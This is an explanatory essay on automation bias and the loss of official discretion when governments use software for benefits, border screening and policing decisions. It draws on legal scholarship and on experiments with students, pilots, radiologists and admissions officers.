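# Automation bias and the loss of official discretion in data-driven government and security decisions

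## Discretion, automation bias and due process: the basic ideas

Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output of an automated system instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists working with NASA on aircraft automation gave it that name in the 1990s. It has since become a concern for lawyers because governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, how long an offender stays in prison, who may board an aeroplane and, in war, whom to attack. Officials once made most of these decisions on their own judgement, within legal limits, and lawyers call that freedom discretion. Critics argue that software erodes discretion even when an official still signs the decision. This criticism can refer to two different problems. An official may be able to disagree with the software but fail to do so, or an agency may have left the official without the power, time or information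 to disagree.

### Rules and discretion

Lawyers start by contrasting rules with discretion. In *Discretion and Rules*, Schneider (1992) describes a rule as a binding and precise direction that tells a judge how to decide a case. Judges have discretion when they have consulted all the legal materials and are still "left free by the law to decide one way or another". An official's discretion is therefore a lawful freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the facts of a case. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for British civil servants, draws the same contrast between duties, which are mandatory, and powers, which always leave some choice to the decision-maker.

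Suppose a benefits statute contains two rules. A claimant who misses a monthly interview must lose that month's payment, but an officer may continue the payment if stopping it would be unreasonable in the circumstances. Maria misses her March interview because she is in hospital with a broken hip. A nurse writes to the benefits office to explain, and a clerk scans the letter into Maria's file. Under the first rule alone, she would lose the payment, though the legislature presumably wanted to encourage attendance, not to punish people who were unable to attend. An officer who reads the letter can use the second rule to continue the payment, which would be an ordinary lawful decision and not a favour to Maria.

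The legislature could add an exception for hospital stays, but the next claimant would miss an interview for some other reason, such as a funeral or an appointment letter sent to an old address. Schneider argues that a state regulating millions of people needs broad rules, and that broad rules are bound to be incomplete and to fail in some cases. Discretion corrects some of these failures, but it also allows the officer who accepts Maria's letter to refuse an identical one from a claimant he dislikes. Schneider does not think that either rules or discretion is always preferable, and he argues that real legal systems choose between mixtures of them. Anyone who objects to software in a benefits office therefore has to consider how good the officers' judgement was before the software was introduced.

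Discretion is also narrower than the word suggests. The Government Legal Department advises that even a power that looks unlimited must be used reasonably, for the purpose for which Parliament gave it, and with attention to the relevant factors. Ruiz-Tagle goes further in *From Discretion to Expert Judgement*, arguing from the English planning system that the usual definition of discretion as free choice hides the fact that officials mostly exercise expert judgement under legal standards. On that view, Maria's officer has little to choose and is working out whether a hospital stay makes the stoppage unreasonable. The distinction matters when governments introduce software, because taking away an official's freedom to choose may wrong no one, since nobody owes officials that freedom, but a claimant like Maria has some claim to have a competent person judge her circumstances.

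### Four ways to divide the work

Maria's office could divide the work between officer and software in at least four ways.

The officer may decide alone, after reading the letter in the file. A computer may store the file, but it does not recommend an outcome.

In decision support, software scores, ranks or recommends, and a person formally decides. For example, a program checks an attendance record and recommends stopping a payment, and an officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) calls such decisions partly automatic and gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an automated credit assessment.

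The software may decide unless the officer overrides it. Maria's payment then stops on the first of April unless somebody intervenes. If an officer never gets round to her file, she loses her payment, whereas with advisory software it would have continued. Legislation can create this arrangement by allowing a person to substitute their own decision for the system's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), guidance for people who instruct Australia's federal legislative drafters, raises the question of whether the claimant can take the substituted decision to merits review, in which a reviewer reconsiders the decision itself and not only its legality.

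Finally, the software may decide with no override. The payment stops and no officer can restart it, although Maria may be able to appeal afterwards.

A stoppage that takes effect before any person has judged Maria's case is an automated decision, even if an override exists. In August 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel income support without considering the job seeker's circumstances. Australian drafters treat such decisions as needing express authority in legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) also warns that the risk grows with how much human cognition a decision requires, and its typical examples include provisions that give the decision-maker a discretion. The second sentence of Maria's statute is such a provision.

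The four arrangements are distinct on paper but can be hard to tell apart in practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make an adequate one. If Maria's officer has ninety seconds per file and a screen that does not show scanned letters, the software still formally only advises, but the officer in effect has no override. Laws that promise people a human decision-maker therefore have to say what that human must be able to do.

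### Automation bias and its two errors

The researchers who named automation bias divided the errors it causes into two types. Skitka's *Automation*, submitted to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. It defines a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

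Both errors could happen in Maria's case. Suppose the software recommends stopping her payment and the officer accepts the recommendation, although the nurse's letter is one click away. This is a commission error, whether the officer never opened the letter or read it and gave it too little weight because of the recommendation. For the omission error, suppose the program also marks vulnerable claimants in red on the list of coming stoppages. It cannot read scanned letters, so it does not mark Maria. The officer, who has the file open and would otherwise have looked through it, takes the missing mark to mean that nothing is wrong.

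More recent definitions are similar. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is more precise about what counts as too much, saying that people with the bias monitor less than is warranted given the technology's accuracy and the task's importance.

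That qualification matters because following a good system is often sensible. Suppose the software gives the right answer in 95 of 100 missed-interview cases and an unaided officer does so in 85. An officer who always followed the software would make five mistakes instead of fifteen, so even complete agreement with it does not prove bias. An officer is biased if she neglected evidence within her reach because the software had already given an answer, and that evidence would have identified some of the five mistakes. The effort needed to check also matters. Reading a letter takes a minute, but telephoning every claimant might take the office a month, and an officer who declines to do that is hardly biased.

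Researchers can separate automation bias from mere agreement by counting "negative consultations", cases in which a person first judges correctly and then gives way to a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-aided pathology, takes this measure from an earlier review. Maria's officer would be counted if she wrote down "continue", saw the recommendation to stop, and changed her answer. The count isolates bias better than an acceptance rate does, but it has limits. Anyone who defers to a better adviser will sometimes abandon a correct answer, so the count means little unless it is compared with the number of wrong answers the adviser corrected. It also misses omission errors in which the software gave no output. Finally, it requires a record of what the officer thought beforehand, which few offices are likely to keep. Without that record, a 99% acceptance rate might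 reflect excellent software, biased officers, or officers who are afraid to overrule the software.

### Complacency, aversion and obedience

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and either can cause a person to miss a warning. A complacent person stops monitoring the automation properly because other work competes for their attention. An officer who is answering telephones while the stoppage list scrolls past may be complacent without having formed any view about whether the software is right. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

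Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students would perform, and could stake their earnings on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This preference can lead to less accurate predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

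Kahn and colleagues point out that a person with well-calibrated trust shows neither failing, so the absence of one does not imply the presence of the other. These terms are also harder to apply in Maria's office. A forecast about a student eventually proves true or false, but no later event will settle whether it would be unreasonable to stop a sick woman's payment. Figures like "95 of 100" make sense only if there is some agreed way of marking the answers. Where officers and courts disagree about the right outcome, it is harder to say that an officer trusted the software too much or too little.

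An officer who is forbidden to override a recommendation is not showing automation bias when she follows it. Suppose the office manual orders officers to carry out every recommendation. Maria's officer reads the nurse's letter, thinks the stoppage is wrong, and stops the payment because she must. She has made no error of judgement, since the office did not ask for her judgement. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction for the armed forces, treating over-reliance as human error unless the procedures instruct operators to implement recommendations without critical thought. The remedy is to change the manual, since a course on the dangers of trusting computers would not help Maria's officer.

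Some cases fall between automation bias and a lack of real power. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that decision-makers may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. An officer who expects a reprimand for wrongly overriding a recommendation, but not for wrongly accepting one, may follow it even when she can see that it is bad. Her problem is the incentive, and whether it counts as bias or a lack of real power depends on how strong the pressure is.

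### What the law expects of a decision-maker

Due process is the American term for the procedures that the state owes a person before or after deciding against them. British lawyers more often call this procedural fairness, which is part of administrative law, the law that governs relations between government and citizens. The details vary by country and statute, but the general duties are recognisable in most.

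The office should give Maria notice that it proposes to stop her payment, and why, early enough for her to answer. It should also give her a hearing, meaning a real opportunity to put her side, though a letter is often enough. It may also have to give her reasons. The reason "Interview missed" does not tell her why the nurse's letter made no difference, and without that she can hardly know what to appeal against. Statutes often set out these duties. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Decision Making by public bodies* lists duties to serve notice, seek written representations, hold an oral hearing on request, give reasons and inform people of a right of appeal. It cautions that following the set procedure does not guarantee fairness.

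Other duties concern the substance of the decision. Officials must take all relevant considerations into account and leave irrelevant ones out, as the Scottish Government instructs its own decision-makers, and they must not reach a conclusion so unreasonable that no reasonable person acting properly could have reached it. They must also make adequate inquiries, because otherwise they could avoid weighing relevant facts by not learning them. The checklist in the Government Legal Department's guide lists investigating and gathering evidence as a separate step before the decision. If a program uses only the attendance record and the officer relies on it without looking further, nobody has weighed the nurse's letter.

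Two more duties bear directly on software, and both appear among the grounds of legal challenge in the Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021). An official must not fetter her discretion by binding herself to a rigid policy. Maria's office may have a policy of normally stopping payments after a missed interview, as long as officers remain willing to hear why a case is different. CLIC's *fetter of discretion*, a legal information page from Hong Kong, explains that a blanket policy is objectionable because it settles the outcome whatever the facts and so closes the decision-maker's mind. A court can quash the resulting decision. An official also must not hand the decision to someone else without legal authority. If the statute gives the power to "an officer", a contractor may not exercise it, and arguably a computer program may not either.

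These duties apply to both the biased officer and the obedient one, though the fault differs. The officer who ignored the letter because she trusted the software has failed to consider a relevant fact, and a court need not decide why she ignored it. Where the manual forbids overrides, the fault lies in the policy, which has fettered a discretion that the statute conferred. If the statute had only its first sentence, there would be no discretion to fetter, and software that stopped Maria's payment would be applying the law as written. Her complaint about the harsh outcome would then be with the legislature, though she might still be owed notice and a chance to show that she had attended.

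### Simple software is enough

None of this depends on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large numbers of examples. Maria's program could be a single instruction to stop the payment if the month ends with no attendance on record. An officer can trust that instruction too much, and an agency can make it impossible to override. The "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers wrote down rules that specialists gave them, already had trouble with what Zuiderveen Borgesius calls "the messy reality of the world". Dietvorst and colleagues count any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule as an algorithm. Bengio and colleagues note that the early evidence of automation bias came from settings such as aviation, where the automated systems involved no AI.

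Simple automation is not always objectionable either. *Big Data in Public Administration*, from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, gives the example of primary school places in Cambridge, which an algorithm allocates without controversy using criteria such as catchment area, siblings at the school and straight-line distance. Those criteria leave an official little to weigh. Machine learning, however, makes the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because nobody may be able to explain how the system reached its output.

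Lawmakers and agencies faced this problem well before the growth of AI. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allowed computers to make decisions for which an official was responsible, according to the same blog. Australian government agencies have used automated decision-making since 2001, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019) updates a 2007 guide, which built on an earlier report with 27 principles for keeping automated assistance consistent with administrative law. Under the checklist in the 2025 edition, agencies should map whether a decision involves judgement or discretion, and take legal advice on whether automating it would be lawful and appropriate. An agency that did this for Maria's statute could probably automate the check on whether she attended, but it would have much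 more trouble automating the judgement of whether stopping her payment was unreasonable.

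## The argument that big data displaces official judgement

Critics of government software often combine several claims that are easier to test separately. They argue that agencies hold more data than their staff can read, so software has to sort the cases before anyone looks at them. Staff then go along with the software's output, or they lose the power and time to do anything else. But due process depends on an official who can hear a person's side, weigh it and explain the result. The critics conclude that notices, hearings and appeals still exist but protect people less than they used to.

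Each of the main texts supplies part of this argument. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis described how computers took over individual decisions in two large agencies. The American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearings and public rule-making fail once software applies the rules. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Crawford and Schultz started from private-sector analytics and turned to American cases on government hearings for a way to redress the harm that predictions can do. David Lyon extended the argument to intelligence agencies in *Surveillance, Snowden, and Big Data* (2014), starting from Edward Snowden's revelations about the US National Security Agency (NSA).

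These authors studied different kinds of software. The Dutch computers applied rules that a legislature had written, while an intelligence agency's programs may search for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Claims about one kind may therefore not apply to the other.

### How Dutch officials lost the student grants

Bovens and Zouridis begin with "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants were an example. They judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department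 saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it. Printing letters required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required the same facts about everyone. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 statute then laid down the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well, because students were entering their own data.

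Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. A new law then replaced this process with fixed administrative penalties. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency's computer turned the files into fines that no person had looked at. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing.

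Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Automation bias could explain only the screen-level stage, when officers still handled cases on a computer. In the other two, the legislature and the agency decided how much power officials would have, and detailed statutes did as much as computers to remove it. Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that law with an "if/then" structure is much easier to automate than law that tells officials to weigh competing interests. They limit their claim to agencies that process thousands of cases under legal rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will go the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later used the same label for organisations that apply data science to plan their resources and interventions.

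### More data than anyone can read

Few dispute that intelligence agencies collect more data than their staff can examine. During a lawsuit over the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, Theresa Shea, a senior NSA official, stated that "the vast majority of that information is never seen by any person". Aradau and Blanke (2015), in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, point out that officials meant this as a reassurance, on the theory that nobody's privacy suffers if only a computer looks at the records. The statement also gives anyone worried about official judgement cause for concern, since a program must then be selecting which records an analyst sees. Aradau and Blanke reject the sharp separation of humans from machines on which the reassurance depends, and prefer to study how the two divide the work.

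In a benefits office the claim is weaker. An officer can read a claimant's file in a few minutes, but the office has too few officers. That shortage is partly a choice. Citron reports that Texas expected its automated benefits system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, and that Florida's department cut its workforce by 43% after automating. These states could have kept processing claims with more people, at greater expense. So when an agency says that software *must* sort its cases, the reason may be that it has not budgeted for enough staff.

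Sorting determines which people an official considers at all. *Life Beyond Big Data* describes analytics as directing human attention to particular people while discarding much of the context from which the software extracted them. Lyon, quoted by Richards in *Needles in Haystacks*, warns that searching a haystack of data for a few needles brings "a high probability of false positives", which are likely to harm specific people.

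Suppose 100 of ten million travellers are dangerous, and a program flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so although it is right about 99% of all travellers, only roughly one in a thousand of those it flags is a threat. Whether this causes harm depends on how officials use the list. If they treat a flag as proof, they will wrong a great many people. Or they may get so used to false alarms that they let the 99 dangerous travellers through.

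Richards is unconvinced by much of the criticism. He questions whether collecting data amounts to surveillance when people see only a fraction of it. He also observes that the authorities usually knew of the attackers before a terrorist attack but had failed to recognise how urgent the threat was. If so, people were still setting the priorities, and they sometimes misjudged them.

Elizabeth Joh (2016), by contrast, argues in *The New Surveillance Discretion* that big data gives the police more discretion. American police have always been free to decide whom to watch, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, barely constrains that decision. In practice, a shortage of officers limited how many people they could watch. Software that scans social media posts or camera footage removes much of that limit, and it can identify suspects before the police are looking for anyone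 in particular. Joh cites a tool already in use in Chicago, where the police identified high-risk people from their social networks.

Joh was partly describing the future, since she said no department yet had all the abilities she listed. But the word "displaces" is ambiguous when applied to her argument, because big data may affect a department's discretion and an individual officer's differently. A police chief with a list of 400 names can choose among people she would never have heard of without it, so the department has gained discretion. The officer she sends to question number 17 on the list may have less discretion than one who found his own suspects.

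### Deference and lost power

Citron's evidence that staff defer to software comes from state benefits systems, especially Colorado's. The Colorado Benefits Management System went live in September 2004 and issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the rules. The state's error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. In Texas, auditors ran six food stamp test cases through a similar system, and it got four wrong. In both states, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions.

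Citron concludes from this that having a human reviewer makes little meaningful difference to a system. She attributes the failure to automation bias and predicts that it will get worse as rules grow more complicated and workers forget how to apply them unaided.

The error rates show that review failed, but not why. A worker who trusted the computer would have let the mistakes through, and so would a worker who could not see which rule it had applied. Neither Colorado's system nor Texas's kept an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so the second explanation is at least as plausible. Citron's footnotes also report that Colorado's workers entered fake data to get around the system's faults, and that officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. This fits badly with blind trust, because at least some of these people knew the computer was wrong but had no legitimate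 way to overrule it.

Bovens and Zouridis cite better evidence of misplaced trust from a study of expert systems by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson. The legal quality of decisions improved greatly when the software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level office, where a person and a computer share the decision, may be the worst of their three arrangements. This poses a difficulty for proposals to put a human back in front of the screen. Laboratory experiments can separate trust from lack of power more clearly than office records can.

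For *Decisions at the data border*, Alexandra Hall (2017) interviewed 25 staff at a European centre that screens airline passengers. One set of programs compares passport and visa details with watchlists, and another compares booking records with risk profiles, such as common drug-trafficking routes. When a program reports a possible match, a junior processor checks it against other data. A senior colleague checks it again, and an alert then goes to officers at the port, who decide what to do with the passenger.

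The processors thought that their judgement mattered. One described a man who kept flying from Nairobi to London and on to Dubai, which looks suspicious but might be cheaper than flying direct. But those who had been front-line officers missed the power to decide whether to detain someone or let him leave voluntarily. A senior processor said that junior staff "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all", and another processor said their own job was to pass on a decision for somebody else to decide about.

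Hall treats screening as an uncertain practice of working out what is really there, and she traces "discretion" to a Latin term that once also meant discernment. On her evidence, the processors still use skilled judgement to decide whether a passenger is the person on the list, but they have lost most of their discretion because they have no choice about what follows if he is. Hall could not observe them at work for security reasons, and interviews cannot show how often they reject a match or how often they should. The centre also divides each case among so many people that each can believe the real decision is made elsewhere.

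### The people who write the rules

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves to the designers, who must decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, designers coded the travel expense rules according to a reading of the law that a court later rejected. Choosing a threshold also involves discretion, and the choice can affect more people than a border officer would meet in years. In the airport example, a setting that flagged 0.5% of harmless travellers instead of 1% would flag about 50,000 fewer of them, but would probably miss some dangerous ones.

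Calling this discretion is a little misleading, however, because designers never weigh the facts of anyone's case. Their power is closer to a legislator's. Bovens and Zouridis accept this and treat it as a problem of political control. They would let parliament examine how law is translated into software, and they would publish the decision trees. Citron makes the same complaint about the United States, where agencies must normally announce new rules and invite public comment, but a programmer can change a rule without noticing. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and she fears that a programmer might code only the three-month limit.

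How easily a policy can be coded can also affect whether an agency adopts it. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal services worker who said that information technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be expensive to automate. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron argue that automation can also weaken the case for agencies' authority. Legislatures gave agencies power because they were expert and nimble, and an agency that automates away both qualities undermines that justification.

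### Hearings before an official who trusts the computer

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing before ending a person's welfare payments. The person must be able to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses before an impartial decision-maker. Citron doubts that such a hearing is worth much if the hearing officer assumes that computers are right. American courts disqualify officers who have a personal connection with a party, but not for trusting a computer. A claimant might overcome that trust by having an expert explain the software's mistake. However, the usual legal test works against her, because under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy from an extra procedure against what it costs the government.

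Citron replies that the test counts the benefits wrongly. Suppose an expert costs $40,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000 in benefits. A court that looks only at her case will refuse the expense. But if the same flaw would affect 2,000 later claimants, correcting it saves them $6 million. Even if experts found a flaw in only one case out of ten, the expected saving would be $600,000. By contrast, a school that must give suspended children an extra hearing pays for one with every suspension.

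The reasoning is sound, but it depends on agencies correcting the flaws people find. Colorado's system wrongly imposed income limits on women with breast or cervical cancer, and the state took about two years to fix the rule even though newspapers had reported the error.

Administrative Law Matters notes that officials have traditionally had to justify decisions by causes, while machine learning offers correlations. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) worry that scoring can "launder" biased and arbitrary data. They want regulators to test scoring systems and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

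Defenders of automation can reply that due process does not always require human judgement. If the law fixes a penalty for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, the driver needs to know the accusation and be able to show that it was not his car, but nobody has to weigh his character. The Dutch agencies also kept people to handle objections, and the court's rejection of the travel expenses rule suggests that review could still work. One successful appeal of that kind can correct the decision for every student.

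This reply covers mistakes about the facts and the law, but not cases where the rule itself works badly. Bovens and Zouridis say that arbitrariness used to come from biased officials and can now come from excessive rigidity, when a system cannot take a relevant fact into account. They propose hardship clauses, which would work like the second rule in Maria's statute. These clauses would restore discretion, but someone would need the time to use it.

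### The case for less discretion

Street-level officials could also judge people unfairly. The grant for the girl who could sew depended on an official's ideas about girls, and she may never have known. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai start from the well-documented errors and biases of human administrators and ask whether a given tool would do better than the status quo. Critics who measure software against an attentive official with plenty of time do not make that comparison.

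Even officials without prejudices are inconsistent. Suppose two officers separately read the same 100 files of claimants who missed an interview. Each decides to continue 50 payments, but they disagree about 30 of the files. The office's statistics would look even-handed, although 30 people's income depended on which officer read their file. Unlike an unfair average, this inconsistency would show up only if the office paid two people to do the same work, which offices seldom do. A fixed program avoids the problem because it always gives the same answer when the facts are the same.

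A program also gives an answer quickly, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. An agency can test a program in ways it cannot test a clerk. It can run thousands of invented cases through the code before launch, change one fact at a time to see whether the claimant's sex or address alters the outcome, and rerun old decisions after correcting a mistake. One of Hall's processors made the argument on democratic grounds, saying that a state should not pay civil servants to make capricious or inconsistent decisions.

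Citron accepts much of this. She thinks automation is better where consistency matters more than discretion, where human bias is the greater danger, or where the decision does not depend on the particular situation. She would not automate decisions under laws that say an official "may" act or that let people plead extenuating circumstances. Software could still help with those decisions by listing the relevant factors and requiring officials to record how much weight they gave each.

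The advantages depend on agencies doing the checking, and Colorado piloted its system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it across the state. Consistency also spreads mistakes. A prejudiced officer harms the people in her own caseload, some of whom may get a fairer colleague next time, whereas a coding error applies in every office until someone fixes it. The error may be easier to find and prove, but that does not immediately help a claimant who has lost her medical cover.

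### Evidence that would settle the claims

Researchers could test the claim about volume with an agency's workload figures. If a staff the size of the one employed before automation could read every file, the agency chose to sort by software and could choose otherwise. Researchers could test whether sorting controls attention by having officials examine a random sample of the cases the software passed over. Many serious cases in that sample would mean that the sorting hides things officials would have acted on. If Joh is right, the police will watch more people after adopting such tools and will remain free to ignore an alert. Evidence that a department punished officers for ignoring alerts would count against her claim, at least as it applies to officers.

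Researchers could test deference by counting negative consultations in cases where the output is known to be wrong, while giving some officials more time, fuller files and clear permission to disagree. If these officials caught many more errors than the others, lack of power was the main problem. If they still accepted wrong answers with the contrary evidence in front of them, the cause was automation bias.

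An experiment can test whether outcomes change when claimants raise unusual circumstances, but not whether a person is owed a human listener, which is a question of principle. The share of appeals that succeed cannot show on its own whether procedures have become hollow, because a fall could mean better first decisions or more trusting tribunals. To test that claim, independent reviewers would have to decide afresh a random sample of cases from before and after automation, including cases that were never appealed. The claim would be seriously weakened if wrong decisions had become rarer and tribunals were correcting at least as large a share of those that remained.

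## Experiments on people who check machines

A benefits office can rarely say how many wrong recommendations its staff let through, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Psychologists get round this by planting the errors themselves. Most later work on the subject goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 under the title *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

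### Students in a simulated cockpit

Eighty undergraduates, each working alone at a desktop computer, flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured triangle on a map, and another whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid on the screen that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the map and gauges were always right.

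The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Skitka reported to NASA that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Commission errors were more frequent than these omission errors. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

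The aid still improved students' overall scores. Those with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, its users gave about 83 right responses and the others about 72. On the other 12, its users gave about six fewer right responses. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong about roughly one event in five, though they might well have checked a worse aid more often. The totals also count every event equally, but on a real flight missing an engine fire is much worse than missing a radio call.

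The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Many of them still followed it, even though the same screen showed instruments that they knew to be perfect.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today (2000). A student has to look away from the moving target to read a gauge, while the aid's message gives her the same information without that effort. After a few dozen correct messages, looking at the gauge starts to seem like a waste of time, and she begins acting on the message alone. She then doesn't look at the gauge when no message comes, and she obeys a message even when it is wrong.

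She also suggested that people defer to a computer as they would to an authority, because they think it is cleverer than they are. Three further studies in her NASA report cast some doubt on this. Participants read about a problem in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear power plant where a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, along with the reliability of each source, for example 99% for one and 80% for the other. They showed no general preference for the computer, and when both sources recommended acting they chose the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to look for contrary evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. But these participants only had to compare printed percentages, while the students in the simulator were also steering an aircraft. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission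 errors partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement, so deference to authority may still play some part.

Participants in the car and power plant studies also leaned towards action when one source recommended it and the other recommended doing nothing, especially if inaction might be dangerous. This tendency may lead officials to follow a program that flags people for intervention, even if they have no particular faith in computers.

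Sharing a task can also make people less careful. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Someone with an automated aid may treat it as another member of the group. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered that questionnaire after the flights, when some may have been looking for a way to explain their performance.

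Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, focuses on attention. People may neglect a gauge because they are busy, but they may also look straight at it without taking in what it shows, because they expect it to agree with the automated aid. An official could likewise open a letter and skim it for whatever fits the aid's recommendation. Telling her to open the letter would not prevent this.

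### Why rare errors are harder to catch

An officer who spends three minutes checking each recommendation will find a mistake about once an hour if one recommendation in twenty is wrong, but only about once every 50 hours if one in a thousand is wrong. In the second case, she may go weeks without finding a mistake, and her manager may ask why she is slower than her colleagues. She also gets little practice at recognising mistakes. She is therefore likely to check less and is less likely to notice an error when one occurs. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review with a similar conclusion, that greater accuracy can strengthen users' trust and with it the bias.

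A more reliable system will usually still be better overall. If a program makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases and officers catch 300, 200 remain. If a better program makes 100 mistakes and officers catch only ten, 90 remain. Claimants as a group are better off with the second program, but a claimant whose case it gets wrong has only a one in ten chance that an officer will catch the mistake, down from three in five. An agency that improves its software therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will catch mistakes as reliably as before, and it may need to make appeals easier to compensate.

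### Pilots, radiologists and admissions officers

The students were earning course credit, and nobody suffered when they missed a gauge. Officials are trained and handle real cases, which might make them more careful.

Professional pilots did not do obviously better. In one simulation of a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described by Aviation Today, the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. They then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Professionals' accounts of how they use a system may therefore be a poor guide to what they do, including when an agency relies on interviews with its reviewers as evidence of careful review.

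Experience seems to reduce automation bias somewhat. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The readings did not decide any patient's treatment. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

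The best evidence from real decisions suggests the opposite. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, which estimated the applicant's chance of admission from academic records and other data. The researchers had built two models with the same method but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Because neither model was known to be worse, the researchers could vary the scores without knowingly disadvantaging anyone.

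On average, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to get in, even where the two models disagreed substantially. If officers had deferred to the scores, the higher score should have improved these applicants' chances.

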